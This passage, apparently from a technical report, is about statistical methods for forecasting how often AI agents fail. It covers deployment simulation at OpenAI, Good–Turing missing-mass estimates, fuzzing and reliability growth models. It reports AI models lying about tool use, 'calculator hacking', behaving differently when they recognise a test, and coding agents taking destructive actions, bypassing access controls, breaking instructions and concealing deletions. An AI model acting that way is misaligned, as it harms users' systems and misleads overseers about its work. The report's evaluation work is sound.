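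The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool. The sample represents only part of OpenAI's traffic. It came from users who let the company use their data to improve its models, and it left out business customers, conversations with attached files and Codex, the company's coding agent.

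The forecasts were compared with two simpler methods. One predicts that each behaviour will be as common as it was with the previous model. The other uses OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a collection of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The collection covers only nine of the harmful-content categories.

Williams and colleagues publicly recorded three hypotheses about GPT-5.4 before they looked at its behaviour in use. They registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. In April, after the release but before anyone on the team had seen the outcomes, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts.

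The first hypothesis was that the simulation would do better than the previous model's rates. The results did not support this, as the simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). The second was that it would do better than the Challenging Prompts, and it did in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). The researchers do not count this as confirmation, because they had corrected errors in the comparison after seeing the outcomes. The third was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in more than about 0.003% of replies, and their audit found none.

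The simulation was more useful when behaviour changed a lot. Across the three transitions between models, harmful-content rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%). Across all 20 behaviours, the simulation predicted the direction correctly for 84% of such changes.

The gap between 92% and 54% is encouraging, but it rests on only 13 cases, and a method that is right 65% of the time could get 12 of them right by luck. Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses concern extremist content, for which that collection recorded no failures by any of the models and so could not show a change. This is a weakness of a small test set, and a larger set of difficult prompts might have done better.

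The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies would be about 15 or about 7. For GPT-5.4, 11 of the 20 rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and the simulation's forecast was closer than the previous model's rate for 8 of them, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. The first hypothesis failed largely because many rates barely changed between the two models, so the old rate was already a good forecast for them.

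The forecasts were much more accurate for some behaviours than for others. Lying about tools rose from 65 to 207 cases per 100,000 replies, close to the 198 that the simulation had predicted. Calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, rose from 11 to 35.2 per 100,000. The simulation had predicted a fall to 1.7, so the actual rate was 21 times the forecast.

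### Why some forecasts went wrong

The forecast for GPT-5.4 could have differed from the real rate because the mix of conversations had changed, or because the simulation did not reproduce the conditions in which the model works. Williams and colleagues separated these two sources of error by running GPT-5.4 in simulation on conversations from its own period of use. This run had the correct mix, so any remaining difference from the real rate had to come from the simulated environment. They measured the effect of the mix by comparing this run with the original forecast, which had used conversations from the time of GPT-5.2.

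The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference, since fixed, between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that serves real users. This is good news for the method because a developer can repair its own simulator, but cannot prevent errors caused by customers changing what they do.

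The mix still matters, however. Many rates varied more from week to week under a single model than between one model and the next. Changes to the model's standing instructions may explain some of this, but the variation still suggests that a profile can become outdated within weeks. Williams and colleagues had drawn their conversations from a long period and concluded that the most recent traffic might have been a better choice.

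Replaying real conversations also makes a test harder to recognise, which matters because a model may behave differently when it detects one. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as real use or a test. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of records from conventional evaluations. They also searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it was reasoning about human oversight or grading. These appeared in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.08% of simulated ones, and between 0.8% and 76% of records from conventional evaluations.

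### Simulated tools for coding agents

A coding agent's work is harder to replay than a chat. An agent may call tools hundreds of times in one task, and each result depends on files and servers that have changed since the original run. Giving an unreleased agent access to the live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to forecast.

Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using Codex. The simulator had access to what the tools had returned in the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, and a database of past tool calls with their results. It could also read from network services but not change anything on them. To measure realism, the researchers showed another model one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asked it which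 was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the extra information, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of it, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing.

When they replayed GPT-5.4's work in this environment, its rates of misaligned behaviour roughly matched those in real use. They then used the environment to forecast that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned in most categories. The match for GPT-5.4 is useful evidence, but it is weaker than a forecast that later proves correct, because GPT-5.4 was already in use. The sample also included only tasks for which OpenAI had a complete copy of the code. The company with the coding agent would have to show that its agent fails at similar rates on tasks without such a copy, which might well include work on live databases.

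### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers do not have OpenAI's records, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Their predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 with recent private data. Using WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would behave better about 64% of the time, which is better than chance but hardly enough to decide whether to release a model.

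In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that estimates from public data had errors about 37 times larger in six categories that seemed closely connected to agents' work, such as claiming to have finished a task or promising to work in the background, than in the other categories. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages. An old profile can therefore give fair results for work that still resembles it but very poor results for other work.

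### How rare a failure replay can detect

A replay can miss behaviours that are too rare to appear in its sample. OpenAI puts the lowest rate these experiments can detect at one in 200,000 messages, but a behaviour with that rate has only a 63% chance of appearing in a sample of 200,000. Sheahan and Carroll note that a behaviour needs a true rate of about 3 in 100,000 to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 conversations, which follows from the zero-failure formula.

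A replay of 200,000 of the coding agent's runs, with the test's mix of work, would contain about 12 unauthorised actions, enough to estimate the total rate roughly. But a kind of failure that occurs once in a million runs would have only an 18% chance of appearing, and a loss that occurs once in 10 million runs would have a 2% chance. Williams and colleagues accept that their method does not cover such rare events and recommend other tests for them.

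The third hypothesis shows how a long tail of rare behaviours could go unnoticed. The researchers assumed that there were at most ten new behaviours, and that their audit would detect any that occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 replies. A behaviour with a rate of 1 in 35,000 would occur 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. With ten such behaviours, the chance of missing at least one is at most 5%, so the researchers arrived at a limit of 1 in 35,000, or about 0.003%.

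But the limit applies to each behaviour separately. A thousand new behaviours, each with a rate of one in a million, would together affect one reply in 1,000, yet each would be below the limit. The audit's sensitivity is also uncertain. The main evidence for it is that the audit would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but calculator hacking was fairly common in that model. A replay can still estimate the total failure rate when there is a long tail of behaviours, provided that the grader looks for any harmful behaviour and not only those on a list. Sheahan and Carroll did something like this when they had a model judge whether each of 10,000 replies contained anything misaligned.

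### When the profile is uncertain

A forecast based on one profile looks more certain than it should if nobody knows the profile exactly. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called HIP-LLM that gives a range of answers instead. It divides the work into domains, such as coding, and subdomains, such as basic Python and data science. It estimates the success rate in each subdomain by Bayesian inference. When a subdomain has few results, its estimate also uses some information from other subdomains in the same domain. HIP-LLM then weights the success rates by the operational profile and adds them up, as in the formula for the coding agent.

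The range comes partly from the prior. The assessor supplies a set of plausible priors, and the method reports the highest and lowest estimates they produce. As a simplified example, suppose the company accepts any prior equivalent to one imaginary success and between 0.1 and 1 imaginary failures. It saw 41 unauthorised actions in its 1,000 runs of data administration, so the estimated rate lies between 4.1% and 4.2% whichever prior it uses. It saw no irreversible losses, so that estimate runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, depending on the prior. A wider range means that the estimate depends more on the assessor's priors and less on the data.

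The profile can be uncertain too. HIP-LLM accepts either fixed weights or a probability distribution over them. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues varied the mix of the two reading tests on which GPT-4o's scores had differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84% on the same tests, so changing the mix from 90% easier-test questions to 90% harder-test questions lowers its overall score by only about 5 percentage points, compared with about 28 for GPT-4o. A buyer who cannot predict the mix of work has good reason to prefer a model that performs evenly across tasks.

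For the coding agent, uncertainty about the profile is much larger than the statistical error. If data administration could make up anywhere from 0.1% to 1% of next year's work, the estimated failure rate ranges from 60 to 429 per million, while the upper confidence bound for the test's own mix was only 74 per million. Another million runs with the same mix would reduce the statistical error but would not help the company predict how much data administration its customers will want.

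HIP-LLM also expresses reliability as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure. At 60 failures per million runs, the agent has a 55% chance of completing its next 10,000 runs without an unauthorised action, and at 429 per million, the chance is about 1%.

The published experiments serve more to demonstrate the calculation than to measure any agent's reliability. Their starting profile, 85% reasoning and 15% coding, came from the sizes of the benchmark datasets. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say this profile is no substitute for real usage data. They also assume that each task starts afresh, and they exclude agents whose memory or tools link one task to the next.

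### Reliability for a particular user

Zhao goes further and proposes assessing a language model's reliability separately for each group of users. Users differ in what they ask for, what they count as a failure, and how they phrase their requests. Zhao cites experiments in which changing only a prompt's format, not its meaning, changed LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. A profile that records how often people ask for something therefore also needs to record how they ask for it.

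The coding agent's failure rate could differ greatly between customers. A customer who only wants routine edits would see about 10 failures per million runs, while one who splits runs evenly between data administration and routine edits would see about 20,500 per million, or one run in 49. The company's average of 60 per million is a fair summary of the whole test, but it is too high for the first customer and far too low for the second.

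Most users, however, have too little data. A customer with 5,000 test runs and no failures can claim an upper bound no lower than 600 failures per million runs, ten times the company-wide estimate. Zhao suggests partial pooling, which HIP-LLM uses within a domain, so that estimates for small groups draw on the results of similar groups. This helps only to the extent that the groups are similar. A company could often do nearly as well by publishing a separate rate for each kind of work and letting customers weight the rates by their own mix of work. This assumes that a customer's tasks of each kind, such as data administration, are about as difficult as those in the test.

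Zhao has not yet tested the full proposal and leaves agents for later work. Anyone assessing an agent would also need to specify its permissions, its tools, the state of the systems it works on and the points where a person can intervene. Each of these can change while the model stays the same, so Zhao recommends giving every claim a review date and a list of changes that would require a new assessment.

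### Uses that nobody has seen before

All these methods depend on some idea of how the agent will be used, but a new agent may create uses that did not exist before. Strigini and Littlewood raised this difficulty in 1997. They thought engineers could simulate the demands on a control system for a well-understood machine, but that demands on business software were harder to predict, because having the software leads users to do things its designers never imagined. General-purpose agents look like an extreme case. People give an agent more ambitious work as it becomes more capable, and it has probably been tested least on that work.

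Musa thought that developers exaggerated the problem. In the StickyMinds article he points out that they can usually get usage data from an earlier release, a similar product, or the business case that justified the project. Otherwise they can make reasonable estimates, and he argues that a profile with errors is far better than none. His argument is convincing when the profile is used to decide where to test, since a moderate error then misdirects only some of the effort, but less so when it is used to bound a failure rate. The coding agent fails about 4,000 times as often at data administration as at routine edits, so a small error in data administration's share of the work can produce a large error in the estimated overall failure rate.

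Evidence from OpenAI suggests that Musa is right about ordinary upgrades. Between successive GPT-5 models, the change in users' conversations would by itself have produced errors of no more than a factor of about 2.5. But all of those models served the same chat product, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the result would hold if a model's abilities suddenly expanded. Errors can be very large when the old profile contains little of the new work, as they were for agent-related behaviour in the WildChat study.

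Reweighting cannot solve this problem, because a kind of work that never appeared in the test has no failure rate to reweight. If a share s of next year's runs is of such a kind, the most that the company can establish from testing alone is

overall rate ≤ (1 − s) × (bound for the tested work) + s.

If 1% of the agent's work is untested, the bound is above 10,000 failures per million, since the agent could fail every time on that work. Nobody would expect it to, but the reason has to come from outside the test, such as the new work's similarity to work the agent already does well. For irreversible losses, even 30 untested runs a year out of 10 million would add 3 per million to the bound, as much as the bound from the test alone.

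The company can avoid some of this uncertainty by controlling which tasks the agent does. It could deny the agent access to production databases until it has tested the agent on more database work, or require a person to approve any task of a kind it hasn't tested. The share of untested work then depends partly on a rule the company can enforce, and less on a prediction of how customers will use the agent.

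The company can also measure the profile much faster than the failure rate, because every run shows what kind of work the agent was given, whether or not the run fails. At 10 million runs a year, the agent does about 27,400 a day. With the test's mix, about 27 would be data administration. If the true share were 1%, there would be about 274, and the company would know by the end of the first day that its estimate was out of date. At the higher failure rate, the agent would have taken about 12 unauthorised actions by then.

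This monitoring detects only changes that show up in the company's categories. Suppose all 41 failures in 1,000 data administration runs came from the 50 runs that were database migrations. If customers began to use half of their data administration runs for migrations, the failure rate for data administration would rise tenfold, even though its share of all runs stayed the same. The company would have to record migrations separately to see the change before the failures occurred.

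## The share of failures that testing has not yet revealed

The company can recognise a new kind of work as soon as a customer asks for it, but it learns of a new kind of failure only when the agent fails that way. It can still estimate how often new kinds of failure will occur by using the number of kinds that appeared only once in its test. Of the 40 kinds of unauthorised action in the test, 30 appeared once, five appeared twice, and five appeared between three and six times each.

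### The Good–Turing estimate

The standard way to estimate the missing mass, the total probability of the failure modes not yet seen, comes from the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

missing mass ≈ f₁ / n,

where f₁ is the number of modes that appeared exactly once and n is the number of runs. For the coding agent this is 30 in a million, or 3 in 100,000, which is half of the total failure rate of 6 in 100,000. If the mix of work stays the same, about 300 of the 600 unauthorised actions that the company expects next year will be of kinds its reviewers have never seen.

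This works because the next run is much like a run picked at random from the test. The picked run shows a kind of failure absent from the other 999,999 runs only if that kind appeared exactly once in the whole test. Thirty runs meet this condition, so the chance is 30 in a million. The next run has almost the same chance of showing a new kind of failure, since it is one more draw to compare with a million others.

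The algebra is short. A mode with probability p appears exactly once in n runs with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1), and it stays unseen with probability (1 − p)^n. Summing over all modes gives

expected value of f₁/n = Σ p(1 − p)^(n−1)

expected missing mass = Σ p(1 − p)^n.

The terms differ by a factor of 1 − p, which is almost exactly 1 for a rare failure mode, so the estimate is slightly too high on average. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) cites a proof that this bias is at most 1/n. For the coding agent, it is about 1 in 100 billion.

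The derivation assumes nothing about how many failure modes exist or how rare they are, so the estimate still works when there are many rare modes. It is right for both of the agents that fail once in 10,000 runs. In a million runs, the agent with 10,000 equally rare modes would show about 99 of them exactly once, giving an estimate of about 99 per million, which matches its true missing mass. The agent with a single mode would show that mode about 100 times, so the estimate is zero, which is also correct.

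The method assumes that the runs are independent draws from the work the agent will do. Suppose that 20 of the 30 kinds seen once came from the 1,000 runs of data administration, and that those kinds occur only in that work. If data administration grows from 0.1% to 1% of the work, the missing mass rises from 30 to about 210 per million.

The estimate also does not account for severity. The unseen kinds of failure might be harmless, or they might include the first irreversible loss. Applying the formula to irreversible losses alone does not help, because the company has seen none, so f₁ and the estimate are both zero. For those losses, the company has to rely on the zero-failure bound.

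### How precise the estimate is

Rajaraman and colleagues showed that when nothing is known about the distribution, the average squared error in the worst case is between 0.6080/n and 0.6179/n for a large number of runs n. In that case, the typical error with a million runs is about 780 per million, 26 times the company's estimate.

That guarantee is useless here because it has to cover distributions that look nothing like an agent's failures. The lower figure comes from a test of a million runs with about 1.17 million equally likely kinds of outcome, where the kinds that have not occurred by the end still hold 43% of the probability. By contrast, nearly all of the coding agent's runs have the same outcome, in which nothing goes wrong.

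The counts themselves give a much better idea of the error. Rajaraman and colleagues also derived a formula for the squared error that uses f₁ and f₂, the number of modes seen exactly twice. When failures are rare, its main part reduces to

squared error ≈ (f₁ + 2f₂) / n².

For the coding agent this is 40/n², so the typical error is 6.3 per million. An approximate 95% interval for the missing mass is 18 to 42 per million, or 180 to 420 failures a year.

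The published formula has a leftover term that vanishes faster than 1/n, but the coding agent's rates are so small that this doesn't guarantee the term is negligible. A direct calculation avoids the problem. Suppose each rare mode's count is an independent Poisson variable, the usual model for counts of rare events, with mean λ. The mode adds 1/n to the estimate if it appears once, and λ/n to the true missing mass if it never appears. The difference has mean zero and variance (λ + λ²)e^(−λ)/n², which is the probability of seeing the mode once plus twice the probability of seeing it twice, all divided by n². Summing these variances over the modes gives the formula above.

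A long tail of rare failures makes it hard to estimate how many kinds remain unseen or how fast they will appear, even when their total probability is fairly well known. Ecologists often estimate the number of unseen kinds as f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of kinds seen once and twice. This gives 90 for the coding agent, but it would give 150 if only three kinds, rather than five, had appeared twice. A related formula predicts that about 87 of the 90 would turn up in the next 10 million runs, but it treats all the unseen kinds as equally rare. If their total probability of 30 per million were spread over 100,000 kinds instead, the company would see about 300 new kinds in those runs, nearly all of them once. In either case, it should expect about 300 failures of new kinds.

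### Testing as the discovery of species

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) brought these methods from ecology into software testing. An ecologist surveying insects in a rainforest catches as many as possible, sorts them into species, and uses the rare species in the sample to estimate what the survey missed. Böhme treats fuzzing, automated testing with many generated inputs, in the same way. Each input is an individual, and its species is the program's behavior on that input, which could be a type of crash or a path through the code.

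*Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) argues that newer statistical methods allow such extrapolation without assuming that software behaves continuously. Engineers had reason to doubt this was possible because, as Rushby argued in 1992, software can behave quite differently on two similar inputs, whereas a bridge behaves continuously, so a few tests can establish its safety. The Good–Turing estimate, one of the newer methods, does not need continuity because it predicts only how often something new will happen, not what any particular untested input will do.

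Böhme motivates his work by describing a meeting with a company whose fuzzer helps certify the security of medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough, so individual researchers decided from experience when to stop.

For a program that has shown no errors, Böhme suggests counting ordinary behaviours as species. An error would be a new species, so the probability of discovering any new species is an upper limit on the probability of discovering an error. With independent random tests, however, this limit is usually looser than the zero-failure bound of 3/n. Suppose 5,000 of the coding agent's runs each used a combination of tools that no other run used. The species method would give an upper limit of about 5,000 per million on the rate of irreversible loss, while the zero-failure bound is 3 per million. Counting behaviours is more useful for judging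 whether further testing is still revealing new ones.

### When the search learns from what it finds

Many fuzzers keep any input that reaches new code and modify it to create further inputs, so each discovery makes others more likely and the distribution being sampled changes during testing. Böhme first tested the species methods on one such fuzzer, running it on six programs for a combined 8.2 months, and found the estimates reasonably accurate. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the standard estimators substantially understate the remaining risk in this kind of fuzzing. An engineer who stopped when the estimate looked low enough might have needed to test for orders of magnitude longer to reach that level of risk.

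Red-teamers also choose their next attacks based on what they have found. Suppose they discover that the coding agent will use a password from a log file, and then try 20 variations of that attack. If any succeed, that kind of failure has now appeared more than once, so f₁ falls, even though the testers have learned nothing about the kinds they haven't found. The company should calculate the missing mass only from its randomly drawn runs and keep the red team's discoveries separate.

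Fuzzing researchers have developed corrections for adaptive search. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe one that keeps separate counts for each input the fuzzer is modifying, makes an estimate for each input, and weights that estimate by how often the fuzzer chooses the input. An automated red-teaming system could keep similar records, but human testers seldom choose their next attack with known probabilities.

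### When one run reveals several new things

Lee and Böhme mainly study a different problem, which arises because a single test can reveal many new things at once. In their example, after 99 executions of a program, four pieces of code have each run in only one execution. The 100th execution enters a rarely used part of the program and raises that number to 1,021. Dividing by 100 gives an estimate of 10.2 for the probability that the next execution reaches new code, but a probability cannot exceed 1.

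Lee and Böhme solve this by adapting earlier work by Ma and Chao. They count the executions that contain something seen only once, instead of counting the things themselves. Three of the 100 executions contain such a thing, so the estimate is 3%.

They compared the two methods on eight real programs, running twenty 24-hour campaigns on each. The corrected method's median error was a fifth of the ordinary estimate's. After 24 hours of one campaign on Freetype2, a font library, 425 pieces of code had each run in exactly one execution, but just 59 executions accounted for all of them. When the researchers ran as many more executions as the campaign had already run, 58 of the new ones reached new code. The correction helped much less on the image library Libpng, where it reduced the error by about 5%.

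A single run can also contain several failures. The coding agent might delete a customer's files, switch off the log that recorded the deletion, and then report that nothing had happened. If reviewers had never seen any of these kinds of failure before, that run would add three to f₁. The chance that the next run shows something new is therefore estimated from the number of runs that contain once-seen kinds, rather than the number of kinds. If the company's 30 once-seen kinds had come from only 20 runs, the estimate would be 20 per million rather than 30. The two counts are equal in the example because each failed run contains a single unauthorised action.

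### Situations with too little data

Developers can apply the same reasoning to the situations a system meets, whether or not it fails in them. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, define blind-spot mass as the total probability of situations that appear in the data fewer times than a chosen threshold. The missing mass is the case where the threshold is one. With a threshold of five, they report a blind-spot mass of about 95% both for data from wearable motion sensors and for the diagnoses in 275 hospital admissions.

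The 95% figure is less informative about machine learning than it seems, because it depends heavily on how finely the researchers divide situations into states. When they used sensor tilt and movement intensity to split 14 activities in a public dataset of people's movements into 44 states and then 78, the blind-spot mass rose. The 95% comes from a still finer division. Their two motion datasets contain only about 1,500 and 1,700 short recordings, so for 95% of the recordings to have fewer than five examples of their state, there must be more than 350 states.

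The calculation also leaves out the probability of states that never appear in the data, which is what Good and Turing wanted to estimate. Pal and colleagues present the Good–Turing formula but calculate their results from observed frequencies, which give those states a probability of zero. With a threshold of one, that method would give a blind-spot mass of zero for every dataset.

Even a correct estimate would not be a failure rate, because a model may do well in a rare situation that resembles common ones. Pal and colleagues allow for this by writing overall accuracy as a weighted average of accuracy in well-covered and thinly covered situations. A model that is right 99% of the time in the well-covered 5% and 80% of the time in the rest is right about 81% of the time overall. But measuring accuracy in thinly covered situations takes more data from those situations, where data are scarce.

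### Which prompts to sample again

A tester with a limited budget may want to know both how common undiscovered failures are and where they are. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, studied this with 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark and two small language models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B. They sampled five responses to each prompt, then ran a separate test with 150 responses to each.

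Raising the number of responses per prompt from five to 150 barely changed the overall failure rate, which went from 7.50% to 7.54% for Qwen and stayed at 0.63% for Gemma. But the number of prompts that had produced at least one unsafe response rose from 771 to 1,554 for Qwen and from 84 to 290 for Gemma. If each prompt counts as a failure mode, the smaller test measured the total rate well but missed about half of the modes that the larger test found in Qwen and most of those it found in Gemma.

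Broadwater and Broadwater then trained a classifier on the results of the small test and used it to rank the prompts that had shown no failures. The classifier scored each prompt by its wording and meaning, and had not been trained on results for that prompt or closely related ones. Qwen had 4,923 prompts with no failures in the small test, and it failed at least once on 16% of them in the larger test. It failed on 41% of the tenth that the classifier ranked as riskiest, and this tenth contained 25.4% of the hidden failures. For Gemma, the riskiest tenth contained 18.7%. A tenth chosen at random would contain about 10%.

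Much simpler rankings did nearly as well. For Qwen, ranking prompts by their similarity to those that had already failed revealed 2.4 times as many hidden failures as choosing prompts at random, compared with 2.54 times for the classifier. So failures in this benchmark seem to cluster by topic or wording. The company could use a similarity ranking to decide which database tasks to repeat after the agent misuses a password in one of them.

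However, about three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures were outside the top tenth, and Broadwater and Broadwater warn that a low score does not establish that a prompt is safe. The method can also rank only prompts the tester already has, so it cannot help with kinds of task missing from the list.

### Whether one kind of failure dominates

The argument that agents are hard to test rests partly on the assumption that no one kind of failure accounts for most of the total. Two classifications of real and simulated agent failures give some evidence on this, but they count different things.

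For *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) collected 16,586 issues that users had posted about coding models and tools such as Claude Code. Language models filtered these to 789 candidates, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as safety failures in ordinary use. In one, an agent set up an oversized cloud database for a small dataset, and the developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill.

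Al Hasan and Biswas sorted the incidents into 33 risk types, and an incident could have more than one. Breaking an explicit instruction or constraint appeared in 221 incidents (40.4%), destructive operations in 24.5%, and bypassing access controls in 18.3%. No type appeared in half of the incidents, but a few common types account for much of what users reported.

Their table lists three types that appeared in only one incident each: invented software packages, invented details of the user's file system, and copyright violation. By the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next incident is of a type not yet seen in the collection is at most 3 in 547, or about 0.5%. Two other types appeared twice, so the ecologists' formula gives an estimate of about two unseen types. The table includes three unseen types, such as the use of outdated or vulnerable libraries, which the researchers knew from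 published papers but found in none of the incidents.

The tail looks short partly because of how the failures were classified. Al Hasan and Biswas merged related failures into broader themes until the scheme covered everything. For example, they put infinite loops and memory leaks together under resource exhaustion. The 221 broken instructions also differ a good deal. One agent edited a configuration file after the user had told it only to add new code, and another redesigned part of a program whose structure it had been told to keep. A safeguard that locks configuration files would prevent the first failure but not the second.

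The 547 incidents are also only the ones people chose to report. Users probably report a deleted database more reliably than a small unnecessary change, and nobody knows how many runs produced the incidents, so the true shares per run could be quite different from the reported shares.

In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models in 1,072 simulated scenarios in which another model pressed the agent to do something unsafe. They examined 170 of the unsafe runs in detail and assigned each a primary cause. Four causes accounted for 143 of these runs (84.1%): poor judgement about what the agent had authority to do (48), giving in to pressure (40), misreading the context (29), and failing to think through the consequences (26).

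The same 170 runs covered all 16 of the study's risk subcategories, which include changing the goal of a task and resisting correction. The failures look more concentrated when sorted by cause than by subcategory, though even the largest cause accounts for only 28% of them. Part of the spread across subcategories comes from the test's design, which has exactly 67 scenarios for each one. Real customers would not divide their work so evenly, and most would not spend the conversation urging the agent to break its rules, so neither set of shares is a forecast for ordinary use.

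Both studies are consistent with the premise that no one kind accounts for most failures, but neither shows that there are many rare kinds. Their most common groups are so broad that they could contain hundreds of narrower kinds or only a few.

### How grouping changes the answer

The company could have produced either picture from its own test. The table shows the same 60 failures under five ways of grouping them.

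| Grouping | Kinds seen | Kinds seen once | Share of the largest kind | Missing mass per million runs | Total failures per million runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All unauthorised actions together | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 60 |
| Broad groups, such as password misuse | 12 | 4 | 40% | 4 | 60 |
| The reviewers' original kinds | 40 | 30 | 10% | 30 | 60 |
| Separated by tool and file type | 55 | 50 | 3% | 50 | 60 |
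| Every failure its own kind | 60 | 60 | 2% | 60 | 60 |

The broadest grouping treats all failures as one kind, which leaves testing nothing new to discover. Under the narrowest, every failure is a new kind, so the missing mass equals the total failure rate. Merging kinds can't increase the number of kinds seen exactly once, so a coarser grouping never raises the missing mass. The choice of grouping doesn't change the total failure rate or the pooled upper bound on it.

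The missing mass is the probability of a failure unlike those already seen, so it depends on which failures count as alike. Different groupings can give different answers without any of them being wrong, and a company should choose the grouping that fits the decision it has to make. If it plans to write a safeguard for each kind of failure, it should group together failures that the same safeguard would stop. The missing mass then estimates the rate of failures that those safeguards were not designed for. How the safeguards themselves affect the failure rate is a separate question. If an incident team wants to know how often it will face a failure its instructions don't cover, it should group failures by the response they require.

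A company can deliberately lower its estimate of the missing mass by choosing how to group failures after seeing them. Reviewers can also lower it by accident. They often put odd cases into a category called "other", and if they put ten of the once-seen kinds there, those ten become a single kind seen ten times, and the estimate falls from 30 to 20 per million. The reviewers should write down the grouping rule before the test, count each odd case as its own kind, and have a second person sort the failures independently. If one reviewer finds 30 once-seen kinds and the other finds 45, the difference of 15 per million is larger than the statistical error in either estimate.

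## Reliability growth models and the effect of fixing failures

If the company repaired all 40 known kinds of failure and then stopped, the agent's failure rate would fall to the missing mass of 30 per million. In practice it would also repair new kinds as they appeared, and the rate would keep falling. Reliability growth models forecast how quickly the rate will fall. Engineers record when each failure occurs, fix the fault behind it, and fit a curve to the failure times to predict the failure rate after more use. Yim (2025), in *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models*, counts more than a hundred such models. They differ mainly in their assumptions about undiscovered faults.

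### Three models of a falling failure rate

The Jelinski–Moranda model, from 1972, assumes that a program starts with N faults and that each causes failures at the same rate φ. After engineers have removed i of them,

failure rate = φ(N − i).

Each repair lowers the failure rate by φ, and after N repairs the program has no faults left. As Yim explains, the model also assumes that failures are independent and equally severe, that testing resembles real use, and that engineers correct each fault immediately without adding another.

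The Goel–Okumoto model, from 1979, describes much the same process in terms of the amount of use, t, instead of the number of repairs:

expected failures so far = a(1 − e^(−bt))

failure rate = ab · e^(−bt).

Here a is the expected number of failures under unlimited use, and b is the rate at which each remaining fault causes a failure. The failure rate falls exponentially, so it halves each time the program completes a fixed amount of use.

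Littlewood's model, from 1981, allows some faults to be much more common than others. The faults' rates follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities, with a shape α and a scale set by β. A small α means a few common faults and a great many rare ones. With N faults at the start,

failure rate = Nαβ^α / (β + t)^(α+1).

Once t is much larger than β, this is a power law. When α is close to zero, the program's total use has to double for its failure rate to halve, so each halving takes twice as long as the one before.

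*Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2003) adds up the faults one at a time, which accounts for the difference. A fault with rate λ has a probability e^(−λt) of remaining undiscovered after use t, so on average it contributes λe^(−λt) to the failure rate. If λ is the same for every fault, the total is a plain exponential. If λ varies, the common faults are removed early and the rarer ones remain. After use t, most of the remaining failure rate comes from faults with rates near 1/t, because engineers have already found most of the more common ones and the rarer ones contribute little. If there are faults at every level of rarity, rarer faults keep replacing these as the main source of failures as t grows.

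### The same test, three forecasts

Suppose each kind of unauthorised action comes from one fault, and the company had repaired each fault the first time it caused a failure. The company would then have seen 40 failures in its million runs instead of 60, and the failure rate would have fallen from about 60 to 30 per million. All three curves below start at 60 and pass through 30. The first assumes that every fault causes failures at the same rate, as in the Jelinski–Moranda and Goel–Okumoto models, and the other two use Littlewood's model.

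| | Equal faults | Unequal (α = 1) | Very unequal (α = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults at the start | 87 | 145 | 684 |
| Expected failures in the test, with repairs | 43 | 42 | 42 |
| Rate after the test, per million runs | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Expected failures in the next 10 million runs, with repairs | 43 | 76 | 102 |
| Rate after those runs, per million | 0.03 | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| Total runs needed to reach 1 in 10 million | 9 million | 57 million | 381 million |

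The company could not use the number of failures in its test to choose between these curves, because they all predict almost the same number. After a further year of use, however, their forecasts differ by a factor of about 150. Continued repair would prevent many failures under all of them. The company would see about 40 to 100 failures in the year, compared with 300 if it repaired only the known kinds and 600 if it repaired nothing.

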